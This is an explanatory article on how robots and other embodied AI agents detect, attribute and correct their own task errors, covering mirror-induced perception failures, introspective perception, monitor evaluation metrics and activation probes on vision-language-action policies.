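# How Robots and Other Embodied AI Agents Detect, Trace and Correct Their Own Errors During a Task

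## What does it mean for a robot to detect its own errors?

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body, such as a robot arm on a kitchen counter or a simulated copy of one. Its policy is the learned function that turns observations into movements. Policies have become versatile but still fail often. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on thirty simulated tabletop tasks, and the best, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed about a third of its attempts. Runtime error detection aims to catch such failures while the attempt is still under way, so that the robot can stop, back up or call a person.

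The robots have fairly simple hardware, consisting of cameras, joint sensors and a gripper, but their software varies more. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a VLM and turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. World-action models also predict what the cameras will show next. Some systems split the work between a planner, often a VLM, which chooses the next subtask, and an executor, which carries it out. In an agentic policy, a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra plans and calls ready-made motion tools.

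Suppose a robot is told to move a clean mug from the drying rack into a cabinet. Its policy receives the camera images, the joint positions and the instruction, and predicts an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movements. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for VLAs, describes a loop in which the robot executes some or all of the chunk and the policy then predicts a new one from fresh images. Grasping, lifting and opening the door each take several rounds of this loop. The loop should also include a check that the last step worked, so that the arm does not move towards the cabinet with an empty gripper.

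Robots often make no such check. In 271 of 300 cooking episodes in tests by Huang and colleagues, the world-action model InternW0 switched on the heat before all the ingredients were in the pot. Even a robot that does check can't notice errors between observations. If a domino starts to tip, the robot continues its planned movements and can't detect the problem until the next images arrive.

### Perceptual, reasoning and execution errors

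The mug can end up on the floor for different reasons. In a perceptual error, the agent has a false belief about the scene. For example, it may mistake the mug's reflection in a glass cabinet door for the mug itself and reach for it. In a reasoning error, the agent may locate every object correctly but still plan to shelve the mug before opening the door, or declare the job finished too soon. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes planning errors of this sort, where the robot could physically perform each action but the sequence of sub-goals is wrong. In an execution error, a physical action does not achieve its intended effect. For example, the mug's handle may slip from the robot's grip even though the plan is sound and the agent has located the mug correctly.

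These errors cause one another. If the agent misjudges the mug's distance by two centimetres, the fingers close on the rim and the mug slips. If the planner doesn't detect the slip, it sends the empty gripper to the shelf. Anyone watching would report a bad grasp, although the first error was in vision. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) documents a similar effect in household simulators, where an object missing from the agent's initial representation of the scene was missing from everything it planned afterwards. In one simulator, ALFWorld, 4.5% of tasks failed while the agent was still building that representation, and only 1.0% failed after it had a usable one.

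For this reason, researchers usually classify failures by the earliest error that mattered. Huang and colleagues label each failed episode by its first unrecoverable error. Physical execution was the largest category for all three systems they diagnosed, at 55.3% of failures for GPT-6 Astra, 41.4% for the VLA G0.5 and 37.2% for InternW0. Perception and reasoning together made up 27.7% for G0.5 and 32.8% for InternW0. In *RoboARC* (2026), a set of physical puzzles, execution accounted for 38% of failed attempts under standard conditions, planning for 25% and perception for 5%. In one perception failure, an agent mistook a post for the ring it was supposed to pick up.

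Such shares depend on the tasks and the method of counting, so they are not fixed properties of robots.

For example, a misremembered object is easier to spot in simulator logs than a motor fault, so automatic rules alone would have overstated the reasoning errors of the two end-to-end policies.

### Policies in front of a mirror

*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean demonstration of perceptual error. It added mirrors to eight tasks from the manipulation benchmark *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), while keeping the task, starting positions and policy the same. There were three mirror conditions: one upright mirror, two mirrors at a right angle, and a reflective tabletop. Without mirrors, the five policies succeeded in 60.8 to 72.5% of episodes. Averaged over the three mirror conditions, success fell by between 10.8 percentage points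 (GPT-6 Astra) and 56.7 points (Rex-M1 Preview). Rex-M1 Preview's success rate fell from 66.7% without mirrors to 4.2% on the reflective tabletop.

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so the arm might have failed because it hit the mirror. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced the mirrors with plain panels of the same shape for two of the policies. In the two-mirror setup, one policy failed only with the mirrors in 25 of 120 matched episodes and only with the panels in 2. For the other policy, the counts were 42 and 3. Between 50% and 88% of the mirror-specific failures involved no contact with mirror or panel. The recordings show two patterns, which the researchers call phantom targeting, where the arm reaches for the reflection, and spatial mislocalization, where it reaches for the real object and misses. They infer both from behaviour and claim only that the behaviour is consistent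 with them.

To an observer, many errors on reflective tables look like clumsy gripping. VPP2, a world-action model, succeeded in 97.8% of episodes on three grasping tasks over an ordinary table but in only 4.4% over a reflective one. In 95.6% of the reflective episodes, the gripper closed and lifted with no target between its fingers. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on those tasks did not change, but its empty lifts rose from two to four in 15 episodes, so errors can occur without changing the final outcome. On real robots, the success rate of the VLA π0.5 also fell, from 77.5% to 27.5%, when the tabletop was mirrored.

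### Noticing, explaining and fixing

Detection means noticing that an attempt is going wrong. Attribution means identifying the component or step that caused the failure, and mitigation means doing something that helps. An agent can succeed at one of these and fail at the next.

In one task, the robot has to press a button in response to a light. Huang and colleagues traced 90 of G0.5's 190 failures on this task to a misread light and another 88 to a response that did not change when the light did. Only eight concerned the press itself or its timing. A detector could flag all of these failures correctly without indicating whether the robot should look again or move differently.

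Knowing the cause may not be enough either. In one of the mirror experiments, a panel hid the blocks and cups from the main camera, which showed only their reflections. Liu and colleagues then described the mirror in the prompt, which in effect gave the policies the cause. Two policies never completed the task under any prompt. GPT-6 Astra touched the cups in every run but finished only one run in five with the original instruction, none with a short hint and one with a detailed description. The samples are tiny, but there is no sign that the explanation helped.

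In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports from about 450 dives of the autonomous underwater vehicle Sentry. They argue that a robot needs to know the cause of a fault, the condition under which it occurs and its effect. On one dive, a methane sensor on the outside of the vehicle created lopsided drag (the cause), which upset the controls above 0.6 metres per second (the condition) and made the vehicle wander off its survey lines (the effect). Because the condition was known, the remedy for later dives was to stay at or below that speed.

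### Where a monitor gets its signal

A runtime monitor is a component that scores, during the attempt, how likely the agent is to be failing. Roboticists sometimes call a system with such a component introspective. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023), the term means that a second learned model uses the raw sensor data to predict errors in the output of the robot's perception. If the vision system puts the shelf 40 centimetres away, the second model might predict that distance estimates are unreliable in the part of the image with the glass door. This sense of the word doesn't require the robot to report on its inner states, as the stricter sense used in research on language models does.

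The most useful way to classify monitors is by the data they use. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into those that use the policy's inputs, its internal activations or its output actions, and compares all of these with an external model that analyzes the robot's camera images.

An input monitor flags unfamiliar images. *EqC* (2026) points out that this is an unreliable sign of error, because an adaptable policy may work well in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a mug can still slip in a familiar one. Activation monitors read the numbers that the policy's network computes while choosing an action. They are fast, taking 0.03 to 0.18 milliseconds per check in tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, but they need access to the network's internals, and a small visual event such as spilled coffee beans may barely change those numbers.

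Action monitors look for erratic output, such as successive chunks that contradict each other. A policy that reaches steadily for a reflection would be hard for them to catch. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore pairs an action check with a VLM that judges whether the robot is making progress. An external model like this can use knowledge about the task that the other signals lack, but it is slow (550 milliseconds per check for the one that Bhardwaj and colleagues timed). Park, Li and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that VLM-based monitors tend to react only after a failure is complete. A mirror could presumably fool the VLM too, since it uses the same cameras as the policy. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that no single signal proves task failure.

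### Scoring a monitor on ten rollouts

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or time limit. The invented table below shows ten rollouts of the mug task with a limit of 60 seconds. The monitor produces a score between 0 and 1 at every step and raises an alarm when the score reaches 0.7. (In practice developers often set this threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to bound an error rate.)

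| Rollout | Outcome | Ended (s) | Highest score | Failure onset (s) | Alarm (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 28 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 2 | Success | 30 | 0.20 | – | – |
| 3 | Success | 31 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 4 | Success | 33 | 0.30 | – | – |
| 5 | Success | 36 | 0.45 | – | – |
| 6 | Success | 40 | 0.80 | – | 22 |
| 7 | Failure | 60 | 0.95 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | Failure | 60 | 0.90 | 20 | 48 |
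| 9 | Failure | 60 | 0.75 | 30 | 52 |
| 10 | Failure | 60 | 0.40 | 25 | – |

The true-positive rate is the share of failed rollouts that raise an alarm, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of successful rollouts that raise one, here one of six, or about 17%. Both rates change with the alarm threshold, so detectors are also compared by AUROC, which doesn't depend on it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. The failure scores higher in all but three of them (rollout 9 scores below rollout 6, and rollout 10 scores below rollouts 5 and 6), so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

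Detection time is when the first alarm occurs, and it averaged 38 seconds for the three failures the monitor caught. Whether that is good depends on when the failure began. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, define failure onset as the point where the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone needs to intervene. They count a detection as early only if the alarm comes at or before the onset. By that measure, the monitor caught one failure in four early. In rollout 8, the alarm came 28 seconds after the mug slipped.

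The 75% and the 0.875 don't measure this. If the alarm in rollout 7 had come at 59 seconds with the same peak score, both numbers would be the same. Even a timer that always went off at 45 seconds would get perfect scores, without ever giving a warning before the onset. Every success is over by then and every failure is still running, so the timer would have a true-positive rate of 100%, a false-positive rate of zero and an AUROC of 1.

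In real evaluations, the length of an episode alone can predict failure. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), successes on a standard simulated benchmark took a median of 13 replanning steps and failures took 28, and the step count alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a clock that used no sensor data with FIPER, a published monitor that combines image novelty with uncertainty about actions. On a pushing task, the clock reached a balanced accuracy of 0.971 and FIPER reached 0.712. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures that raised an alarm and the share of successes that did not. When Li and colleagues changed only the rule for ending rollouts, in 816 new episodes, the clock's balanced accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.965. A score that deducts credit for late alarms was much less affected, and the clock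 never significantly beat FIPER on it.

Long failures can also make a monitor look better than it is. According to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), 64 to 66% of the frames in failed simulated attempts by the VLA OpenVLA came after the failure began. On a physical robot, where an operator intervened, 9 to 14% of the frames did, or about two seconds of footage. Trained on equally few rollouts, monitors reached a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00 in the simulated setting, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 on the robot's two tasks.

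When a failure begins is partly a matter of judgement. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) calls the choice of a single point of failure fundamentally arbitrary when a policy may retry, because a missed grasp followed by a good one is not a failure. An alarm before the robot's time runs out also doesn't guarantee that the attempt can be saved. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restored saved moments from 66 failed simulated rollouts of one policy and tried again from each. Only 14 of the failures contained a moment from which simply continuing met their criterion of roughly even odds of success. Adding a scripted recovery move raised that number to 34. In the other 32, neither option was likely to save the attempt, even with a perfectly timed alarm, though stopping early could still have saved time.

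## How can a robot predict that its own vision is wrong?

A vision system can be wrong without any sign of it. If a detector mistakes a reflection on a tiled floor for a hole, its obstacle map still looks normal, and the robot stops unnecessarily. Introspective perception uses a second learned model, the introspection function, to predict such errors from the raw image. Some versions also predict where in the image the error will occur and what kind it will be.

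### A drone in a forest

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) argued in *Introspective Perception* that a robot can predict vision errors better from the raw image than from the confidence values that many vision systems output. Engineers have to design a confidence measure separately for each system, and the robot has to run the system before it can use the measure. The measure also depends on the same system that may be failing. A separate model may be able to recognize that an image is difficult even when the main system can't interpret it correctly. For example, an overexposed photo may contain too little information to locate trees, but it is easy to recognize as overexposed.

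They tested this on three algorithms that estimate depth from a single camera. They ranked images by predicted reliability and measured the depth error on only the most reliable ones. Ranking by the introspection function gave lower errors than ranking by the algorithm's own uncertainty. For an algorithm with large errors, ranking by its own uncertainty did little better than chance.

In the flight experiment, a small tethered drone flew through dense forest at 1.5 metres per second. Its vision system built a depth map from one camera, and a planner used the map to choose among 78 paths, each five metres long. To get training data, Daftry and colleagues also recorded the forest with a stereo camera, which measures depth more reliably. For each of the 50,000 training images, the target was the fraction of paths that the single-camera system correctly classified as clear or blocked, with the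 stereo result as the reference.

In flight, a failure score above 0.5 triggered an emergency manoeuvre. The drone moved sideways or vertically for three seconds without rotating, because sudden rotation and bad exposure were known causes of error. With this system it flew about 1,000 metres on average without crashing. The improvement over an earlier single-camera system was larger where the trees stood closer together. However, the researchers designed the manoeuvres by hand around known failures, so the improvement isn't due to the introspection function alone. They also had no reference depth during these flights, so it's unclear how many alarms were false.

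Other researchers tried to improve the network's own uncertainty estimates instead. In *Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection*, Humt, Lee and Triebel (2020) pointed out that learned failure predictors need a lot of data from situations where perception fails. Their alternative draws 30 slightly different versions of a network's weights and averages the predictions. On a standard set of small photos, this cut the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 4.57 to 0.18 percentage points. A network's own uncertainty estimates can therefore be quite accurate, at least on photos similar to those it was trained on.

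### Labels from disagreement between sensors

In *IVOA* (2019), Rabiee and Biswas found a cheap way to collect the failure data. They drove a wheeled robot with two stereo cameras and a Kinect, a camera that measures depth with infrared light. Their software picked points on the floor ahead and checked whether the area within ten centimetres of each point was free of obstacles, once with the stereo cameras and once with the Kinect. It then cut out the patch of the left camera's image around that point and labelled it by comparing the two answers:

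| Stereo cameras | Kinect | Label for the image patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Correct, no obstacle |
| Obstacle | Clear | Phantom obstacle |
| Clear | Obstacle | Missed obstacle |
| Obstacle | Obstacle | Correct, obstacle |

A 1.4-kilometre drive produced about six million patches without human labelling. The introspection function learned to predict the label from the patch alone, so the robot needed the Kinect only for training. In a fleet, a few robots with a Kinect could collect training data for the rest.

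Because the function scores each patch separately, its output is a heat map over the image. In one example, it correctly marked the reflections in a puddle as a source of phantom obstacles. The type of error matters for planning because a phantom obstacle causes a needless stop, while a missed obstacle can cause a collision. Rabiee and Biswas grouped the flagged patches and found that the two main sources of error were reflections or glare and the dark strips at the bottom of walls.

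The predictions are specific to each vision algorithm. The researchers trained a separate introspection function for each of two stereo algorithms. One algorithm missed a wall with no visible texture and the other detected it, and each function correctly predicted its own algorithm's result.

### Labels from disagreement across time

In their 2023 general account, Rabiee and Biswas added a way to get labels from a single sensor. They applied it to visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), in which a robot tracks distinctive points from image to image to work out its own position and build a map. As the robot moves, it sees each point from more views, which improves its estimate of the point's position. The software can then calculate where the point should have appeared in an image and compare this with where the tracker found it. The distance between the two, called the reprojection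 error, is the training label.

A robot's shadow moves with it, for example, so a corner of the shadow doesn't stay where a fixed point would, and its reprojection error is large. From errors like this, the introspection function learned to rate shadows, glare and pedestrians as less reliable, although nobody had listed them as problems.

Rabiee and Biswas say that this method doesn't require a high-quality second sensor. In their implementation, though, they used labels only where the motion estimated from the camera agreed with the motion estimated from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Without such a check, a large error in the position estimate could make the labels badly wrong.

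Their system, IV-SLAM, uses the predictions to reduce the influence of unreliable points. SLAM software looks for the camera position that gives the lowest total penalty for reprojection errors. The penalty grows with the square of the error up to a threshold θ, and only in proportion to the error beyond it, which limits how far a single bad point can shift the result. IV-SLAM sets a different threshold for each point:

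θ = θ_max × (1 − c) / (1 + c)

Here c is the predicted error at that place in the image, on a scale from 0 to 1. A point with c = 0 gets the full threshold, one with c = 0.5 gets a third of it, and one with c = 1 has no influence.

A robot using IV-SLAM to drive around a university campus travelled an average of 621 metres between tracking failures, compared with 357 metres using the same software without introspection. IV-SLAM also reduced the position error from 9.20% to 5.85%. On KITTI, a driving benchmark with few difficult scenes, both versions had an error of 0.77%, so the method helps mainly in visually difficult scenes. But on two simulated drives with fast turns, IV-SLAM lost track more often than the original software because it had rejected unreliable points on the asphalt and couldn't find enough new ones to replace them.

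### From vision errors to a choice of route

A vision error doesn't always matter to the task, since the robot may never drive near the phantom obstacle. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, therefore added a second stage, which predicts whether the vision errors will actually stop the robot. They split the probability of failure into two factors:

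p(failure | image) = ∫ p(failure | features) p(features | image) d(features)

The features describe the parts of the image that are likely to cause vision errors. The factor p(features | image) is the probability that the image contains particular features, and p(failure | features) is the probability that those features lead to a collision or a stuck robot. The integral adds up the failure probabilities for all possible features, each weighted by how likely those features are given the image. This assumes that the features contain everything in the image relevant to failure. In practice, the software feeds the output of one network into the next instead of computing the integral.

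Suppose a robot's camera shows a glossy corridor floor, and there is a 75% chance that the vision system will misread the reflections. Robots get stuck in 26% of cases with such a misreading and 2% of cases without one. The probability that the robot will get stuck is then 0.75 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.20.

The robot can take this corridor in 40 seconds or a carpeted detour in 60 seconds, where the chance of getting stuck is 1%. If it gets stuck, a person needs 120 seconds to free it, after which it finishes the route. The expected times are:

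- Corridor: 40 + 0.20 × 120 = 64 seconds
- Detour: 60 + 0.01 × 120 = 61.2 seconds

A planner that ignored vision errors would choose the corridor, while the competence-aware planner chooses the detour. The two routes are equally good when the corridor's failure probability is about 18%.

The planner also updates its estimates as the robot gains experience. If the initial failure probability for every corridor is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. An image that raises the probability to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, multiplies the odds by 24.75. A second such image on a later trip multiplies them by 24.75 again, to about 6.2 to 1, or a probability of 86%. This calculation assumes that the two images provide independent evidence. Because they show the same floor and go through the same network, the network could be making the same mistake twice, and the planner would then become far too confident.

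### Why this needs fewer crashes

An end-to-end classifier that predicts failures directly from whole images would need many examples of crashes, which are rare and expensive. With the two-stage method, the introspection function learns from small vision errors, which are common and which the extra sensor labels automatically. A shadow may produce thousands of bad reprojection errors before it causes a robot to lose its position. Only the second stage needs examples of real failures, which a human operator marks during training runs. That stage receives only the suspicious patches, with the rest of the image blanked out, so it has less irrelevant detail to memorize.

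Rabiee and colleagues compared their two-stage method with an end-to-end classifier trained on the same simulated data. The two performed about equally well in the training environment, but the two-stage method did much better in a new one. This supports the argument, but they didn't vary the number of crashes in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many fewer crashes the two-stage method needs.

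They also compared the planner with one that counts past failures on each stretch of the map and so has to fail somewhere before it can avoid that place:

| Setting | Tasks | Completed with introspection | Completed with failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulation | 100 | 97% | 83% |

In the simulation, the introspective planner avoided 14 of 15 catastrophic failures, such as collisions, and the other planner avoided 9. The introspective planner also did better in the real-robot tests, though those samples are small.

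### Errors that the checker shares

The introspection function uses the same images as the main system, so it might make the same mistakes. Rabiee and Biswas respond that the function has an easier task. If an image is too dark to estimate depth, the function only has to recognize that it is too dark. This argument is convincing for darkness, blur and glare, where information is visibly missing, but less so for a clean mirror, because the reflection is a sharp, well-lit picture of a plausible scene.

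Training could still teach the function to recognize mirrors, as it did with puddles, but only if the labels are right. According to *When Depth Lies* (2026), a depth sensor pointed at a transparent object may return no reading or the distance of a surface behind the object. Reflective surfaces can also distort readings, and the resulting depth map may look plausible. If the stereo cameras and the Kinect both miss a glass door and report clear space, the software labels the patch as correct, and the introspection function learns that glass doors are safe. The labels are reliable only if the two sensors don't make the same mistakes. A sonar sensor, which uses sound, would probably be a better reference for glass than another camera. Even when the two sensors disagree, the method treats the reference as correct, whereas a diagnostic graph compares several modules to find the one at fault.

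VLMs are more capable than the small network, and researchers have started to consider them for this kind of early warning, as in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026). But a VLM can also misread the image. *Guardian* (2025) describes a VLM that checks whether a robot's manipulation has failed. On three benchmarks, 75%, 68% and 93% of its wrong verdicts began with an inaccurate description of the images, and the rest came from faulty reasoning about accurate descriptions.

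### Scenes unlike the training data

The competence-aware planner correctly predicted more than 70% of each type of failure in an unfamiliar simulated environment. Most of its mistakes involved sources of failure that looked very different from the training examples.

Rabiee and Biswas tested this weakness more directly with a neural network that estimates depth. They trained an introspection function in a simulated city and tested it both there and in a simulated residential neighbourhood. For comparison, they trained three copies of the depth network and used the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. The introspection function's F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, fell from 0.69 in the city to 0.65 in the neighbourhood, while the three-network ensemble scored 0.72 in both. This qualifies the claim that raw images are a better guide than a system's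 own uncertainty. But the introspection function did better in both places on a measure that evaluates the predicted probabilities themselves. It also took only 17 milliseconds per image, compared with 245 for the ensemble. The ensemble's good F1 scores depended on calibration with training data, without which it was badly overconfident.

A robot can also estimate how uncertain the introspection function is. In the 2019 obstacle-avoidance study, Rabiee and Biswas ran the function 20 times on each patch, switching off a random half of the units in two layers each time, and measured how much the answers varied. When they discarded the 30% of patches with the most variation, accuracy on the rest rose from about 90% to 96%. The robot needs another way to handle the discarded patches. A novelty score could also flag unfamiliar scenes, but not familiar ones that are hard.

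### What has changed in recent work

Depth estimation has improved a lot since the forest flights. *OptiGeo* (2026) reports that its larger model put 94.6% of pixels within about 5% of the true depth on a set of real images with transparent objects. The remaining errors cluster around glass, mirrors and shiny objects. This makes a single reliability score for the whole image less useful, because the depth estimate may be almost entirely right and still be wrong at the one glass the robot has to grasp.

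To predict vision errors, research on self-driving cars has moved from using raw images to using the vision network's internal activations. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combined activations from four stages of an object detector to predict whether it had missed a vehicle or person. On the smaller of two driving datasets, this method reached AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.84 for the two detectors tested, compared with 0.85 and 0.74 using each detector's own confidence. On the larger and more varied dataset, the advantage almost disappeared (0.80 and 0.72, compared with 0.80 and 0.70).

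This approach also loses some of the benefit of automatic labels, because Keser and Knoll used boxes that people had drawn around objects. Some of the method's apparent false alarms were errors in these labels. In one image, the detector had found distant vehicles that nobody had marked.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a lidar-based detector for missed objects in the area ahead of a car. The monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.704 using the detector's activations over four successive frames, compared with 0.686 using a single frame. The detector's own confidence scored 0.436, worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss but also more that the detector finds with high confidence.

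### The cost of false alarms

With an AUROC of 0.704, the monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues raised many false alarms. When it was set to catch half of the frames with a missed object, it also raised an alarm on 24% of the frames without one. The false alarm rate rose to 64% when it caught 90% of the frames with a missed object, and to 76% when it caught 95%. The test set had 6,019 frames, of which 918 contained a missed object. At the 90% setting, the monitor would therefore catch about 826 of them and raise about 3,275 false alarms, or about four for every correct one. A car that braked at every alarm would brake in about two thirds of all frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor as one signal among several.

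Whether such a monitor is useful depends on what the robot does in response. In the corridor example, an alarm that correctly predicted a stuck robot one time in five would just about justify a 20-second detour, but not calling a person each time.

Some recent systems use reliability estimates without raising an alarm. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) describes a navigation system that keeps unreliable depth readings from reflective surfaces out of the robot's obstacle map. Guessing the missing depth could be more dangerous than marking the reading as unreliable, because the guess might add a surface that doesn't exist. *ActLoc* (2025) presents a model that predicts how well a robot could determine its position from each possible viewing direction. The path planner then points the camera in a direction likely to work, so the robot avoids taking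 a poor image.

These methods all assume that the vision system produces an output, such as a depth map or a list of objects, that can be right or wrong. A VLA turns images directly into actions, so it has no such output to check against a second sensor, and the labelling method can't be applied as is. The method could still work for an agentic policy that calls a separate tool to locate objects. If the gripper closes on nothing where the tool located the mug, the robot has evidence that the location was wrong, although the mug may instead have slipped.

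## What do a robot policy's internal activations reveal about a coming failure?

A monitor can read a VLA's internal activations even though the VLA produces no depth map or object list. A probe is a small model that estimates one quantity from these activations, such as the risk of failure or the share of the task remaining, without changing the policy.

### How a probe reads a policy

Most VLAs are transformers. A transformer cuts the images and the instruction into pieces called tokens and represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers. Each layer of the network then updates all the vectors. To build a probe, researchers record the vectors at one layer during many rollouts and average them over the tokens, which leaves a single vector z for each policy call. The simplest kind of probe is linear:

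prediction = w · z + b

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector z by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. For a vector of 2,048 numbers, the probe has 2,049 parameters, while the policy has billions.

If such a simple probe can predict failure, the activations must already contain the information in an accessible form. Success with a larger probe is weaker evidence of this, because a probe with memory, for example, could itself compute how long the arm has been hovering.

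*SAFE* tests visually whether activations differ between successes and failures. It maps the activations of π0-FAST, a VLA, on LIBERO-10, a benchmark of ten long simulated tasks. The map places similar vectors close together and is made without labels for which rollouts failed. Failures from different tasks landed in the same region, and in one rollout the activations entered it when the robot dropped a pot. But this policy mostly failed by making unstable movements that took the arm out of the camera's view, so the region may just correspond to unusual images. OpenVLA's failures formed many small clusters instead. On a real arm, where the 13 tasks were more varied, the map didn't clearly separate successes from failures.

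### One label for the whole rollout

The SAFE detector learns from rollouts that are each labeled only as a success or a failure, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. Its input is the activations from the policy's last layer, just before the network converts them into actions.

It has two variants. SAFE-MLP passes each step's activations through a small network g, squashes the result to a value between 0 and 1 with the function σ, and adds up the values so far:

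s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

The training loss is the sum of (t − s_t) over all steps for a failed rollout and the sum of s_t for a successful one. Each step adds at most 1 to s_t, so s_t can't exceed t. Minimizing the loss pushes each step's value towards 1 in failures and towards 0 in successes. Each value remains in all later totals, so in a 50-step rollout the first step's value counts 50 times in the loss and the last step's counts once.

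SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of earlier steps, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 directly. Its loss is binary cross-entropy (the paper's formula omits the minus sign):

loss = −Σ_t [y log s_t + (1 − y) log(1 − s_t)]

In a failed rollout, a step scored 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a step scored 0.1 adds 2.30.

On simulated tasks not used in training, SAFE-MLP averaged an AUROC of 0.78 and SAFE-LSTM 0.77. The best alternative, which compared activations with stored examples of success and failure, reached 0.74. For the two policies that assign probabilities to their possible actions, uncertainty measures based on those probabilities averaged only 0.54 to 0.62. The activations therefore contain information about failure that is mostly missing from the policy's confidence in its actions.

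On a real arm, SAFE-MLP's AUROC fell from 0.87 on the tasks it had trained on to 0.64 on new ones. Elapsed time couldn't inflate these results, because all rollouts of a task had the same length. For LIBERO, where successful rollouts end early, the researchers compared scores at the length of each task's shortest rollout.

After one time step, SAFE-MLP had predicted 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the probe was probably responding to the task or the starting scene. Such a forecast can help in deciding whether to attempt a task, but it doesn't identify a mistake that the robot could correct.

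### Finding the failure within the rollout

A single label for a whole failed rollout is misleading for much of it. If the robot approaches, grasps and lifts a mug correctly for 20 seconds before dropping it, SAFE still trains on those 20 seconds as examples of failure. Park and colleagues' Hide-and-Seek also needs only one label per rollout, but it learns which steps are suspicious.

During training, it compares the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one:

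L_inter = max(0, m − highest score in failure + highest score in success)

The margin m is the minimum gap that training is meant to produce between the peak score of a failed rollout and that of a successful one. With a margin of 0.5, a failed rollout that peaks at 0.9 and a successful one that peaks at 0.3 are far enough apart, so the loss is zero. If the successful rollout peaks at 0.6 instead, the gap is only 0.3 and the loss is 0.2. Only the peaks count, so the correct steps in a failed rollout can keep low scores. The peak in a successful rollout might be a brief hesitation, which the detector has to learn not to mistake for a failure.

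Another loss applies within each failed rollout. It treats the largest jump between successive scores as the failure onset and compares the average scores on either side:

L_intra = max(0, m′ − average from the jump onwards + average before the jump)

If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the jump is at the fourth step. The scores average 0.17 before that step and 0.80 from it onward. The gap of 0.63 exceeds the margin m′ of 0.5, so the loss is zero.

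This helps only if the scores are already meaningful. With OpenVLA, balanced accuracy was 0.579 with L_intra alone, 0.825 with L_inter alone, and 0.843 with both.

Park and colleagues tested the method on unseen tasks in LIBERO-10, in a simulated benchmark called VLABench, and on a real arm. The table gives the balanced accuracy:

| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.834 | 0.775 |
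| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.892 | 0.801 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.713 | 0.641 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 0.914 | 0.797 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | 0.972 | 0.878 |

Hide-and-Seek's advantage doesn't hold on every test. On VLABench, a simple comparison with the nearest stored activations scored 0.704, almost the same as Hide-and-Seek. On the cube tasks used in training, SAFE-MLP scored slightly higher than Hide-and-Seek (0.992 compared with 0.966).

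The best evidence for the idea comes from an experiment in which Park and colleagues changed only how the method used the labels. When they applied the rollout's label to every step, balanced accuracy fell by 19.4 percentage points for OpenVLA and 18.6 points for π0.

### Training on the steps before the failure

Podolinsky and colleagues worry that a probe trained on the late steps of a rollout may learn to recognize failures that have already happened instead of ones that are about to happen. After a mug has fallen, for example, the policy's activations reflect a mug that is already on the floor.

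To test this, they used the VLM Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark the failure onset in videos of failed rollouts, which cost about one cent per failure. They then compared four ways of labelling the steps of a failed rollout, with a window of about 2.4 seconds before the onset:

| Scheme | Before the window | Within the window | After the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | Failure | Failure | Left out |
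| Onset | Success | Failure | Left out |
| Post-onset | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Trajectory | Failure | Failure | Failure |

All four schemes label every step of a successful rollout as a success. SAFE uses the trajectory scheme. Suppose the mug slips 20 seconds into a 60-second rollout. The pre-onset scheme labels the first 20 seconds as failure and leaves out the other 40. The onset scheme labels only the period from 17.6 to 20 seconds as failure and labels everything before it as success.

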